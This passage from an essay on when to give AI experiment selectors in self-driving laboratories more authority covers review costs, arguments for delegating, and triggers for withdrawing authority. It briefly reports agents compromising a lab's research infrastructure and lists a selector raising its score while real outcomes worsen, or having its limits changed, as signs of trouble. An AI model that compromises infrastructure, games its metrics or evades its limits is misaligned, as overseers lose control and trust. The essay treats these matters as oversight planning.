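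This is a good reason not to let a selector write the only safety case for giving it more authority. The criticism matters most when the first serious error could be irreversible. It is less serious for the chemist's twelve mixtures, because a mistake at 60 °C in a small vial would show up in later runs and the laboratory could correct it.

#### Levels for hazards as well as autonomy

*Safe-SDL* mentions biosafety levels as one way laboratories have adapted to new techniques. Those levels depend on the hazard of the biological material, while most autonomy scales describe what the system does without people. A laboratory could use both, for example by letting a selector measure finished samples unattended but requiring approval for each new reaction in a sealed vial, however well the selector had done with the samples.

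Existing proposals partly address this question. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* argues that a system has to demonstrate its autonomy through what it is allowed to do, how it uses feedback, how it recovers and which constraints it respects. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* recommends levels 3 and 4 of its scale for shared facilities. A small laboratory that owns its equipment may reasonably choose differently, since its failures affect fewer people.

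None of these proposals specifies how many successful runs a selector should complete before it gets more authority. The 3/*n* rule can give a number, but only after someone has decided what rate of each kind of harm is acceptable.

### The case for delegating sooner

Approval takes time, so a laboratory that counts only the accidents approval prevents will require too much of it. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. At that rate, a ten-hour session includes eight hours of waiting, and halving the wait would shorten the session to six hours. The loss is probably smaller than this suggests, because a waiting agent costs little and its operator can direct other agents in the meantime. But supervision is taking more of people's effort. The same report says that the share of interactive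 sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

The value of review depends on what it prevents. Suppose a chemist spends ten minutes reviewing each of a selector's 300 proposals, or 50 hours. If 1% of them are bad and each would take eight hours to clean up, even perfect review would save only 24 hours of cleanup. She would save time by letting the selector run and cleaning up after it. But review would be worth 50 hours if a bad run could injure someone.

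People also choose badly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but large gaps remain in its judgement about goals. Choosing the next step within a project may be easier. A gentic.news summary of the essay reports that the best model's choice of next step beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. These figures are second-hand, and they would be weaker evidence if the comparison concentrated on sessions where people had gone wrong.

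Even if the model reliably made the better choice 64% of the time, that wouldn't be enough to decide whether it should have more authority. If each better choice gains 1 point and each worse one loses 3, the model's choices lower the average by 0.44 points. A laboratory also needs to know how bad the worst choices are.

Caution can also slow the whole field. Canty and colleagues describe a cycle in which cautious deployment leaves few systems relevant enough to industry to attract funding, and the lack of funding prevents more ambitious demonstrations. In medicine, delay may harm patients.

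Chen and colleagues argue that autonomy is often necessary because there are too many possible experiments to try them all. With four options at each of 32 steps, there are 4³², or about 18 billion billion, possible sequences. This is a strong argument for letting software choose experiments but a weaker one for letting it start them, since a person can still approve a short list.

Much of the benefit may come without giving the selector more authority. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.9 (range 1.5 to 2.8) since October 2025, and attributed about 80% of the improvement to the use of AI in research. At the time, researchers still used the models mainly as assistants. METR acknowledged that its measure covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement.

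The best case for faster delegation therefore applies only to some decisions. Waiting for thousands of clean runs makes little sense when a mistake would waste fewer resources than the review needed to catch it. The chemist could let her selector measure finished samples today and keep approving sealed vials herself while there is little evidence about them.

### When to withdraw authority

OpenAI withdrew authority twice in the summer of 2026. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service used for training and then restored it with significant additional restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. On 7 August, it further restricted its Astra model because of preliminary evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities.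 This second case shows that a laboratory needn't wait for an accident before restricting a model.

A self-driving laboratory could return to approving every run if any of these happened:

- The selector causes a serious accident or a near miss.
- It orders a planted hazard.
- The score rises while an audited outcome gets worse.
- Vetoes in spot checks become more common, or a new reason starts to recur.
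- The candidate pool, objective, software or equipment changes in a way that the record doesn't cover.
- Sensors or logs stop working, so people can no longer tell whether the selector is within its limits.
- Someone changes the selector's limits without approval.

A single serious harm is enough reason to stop and investigate, but minor violations need a threshold, because even a selector with an acceptable rate will have some. If the laboratory accepts a rate of 1%, a selector at that rate has only a 3.6% chance of two or more violations in a planned block of 30 runs, so two would be a good reason to do so.

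A rule that stops everything too easily can also fail, because staff may start to ignore its alarms or switch them off. If false alarms occur in 1% of runs, a laboratory has a 95% chance of at least one in 300 runs. Removing only the affected experiments is often enough. After a problem with sealed vials, for instance, the selector could continue to measure finished samples.

Restricting one model can also shift work to others. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra, the computing power allocated to models of that class for reinforcement learning fell by a further 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. This made up for about 85% of the decrease, so the total fell by about 2%. The shift may be harmless if the other models are safer. But a laboratory that withdraws one selector's authority should check whether another, less tested selector has taken over the same experiments.

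Before restoring a selector's authority, the laboratory should find and fix the cause of the failure, then repeat the tests that the fix affects. Otherwise, it could restore authority because of a run of clean results that was only luck.

The laboratory also has to plan how to withdraw the selector's authority safely. Cutting the power to a hot reactor may turn off its cooling, and a robot that stops mid-task may leave a reactive mixture half made. Withdrawing authority should therefore block new experiments at once, while those under way finish or follow a shutdown procedure the staff have rehearsed.
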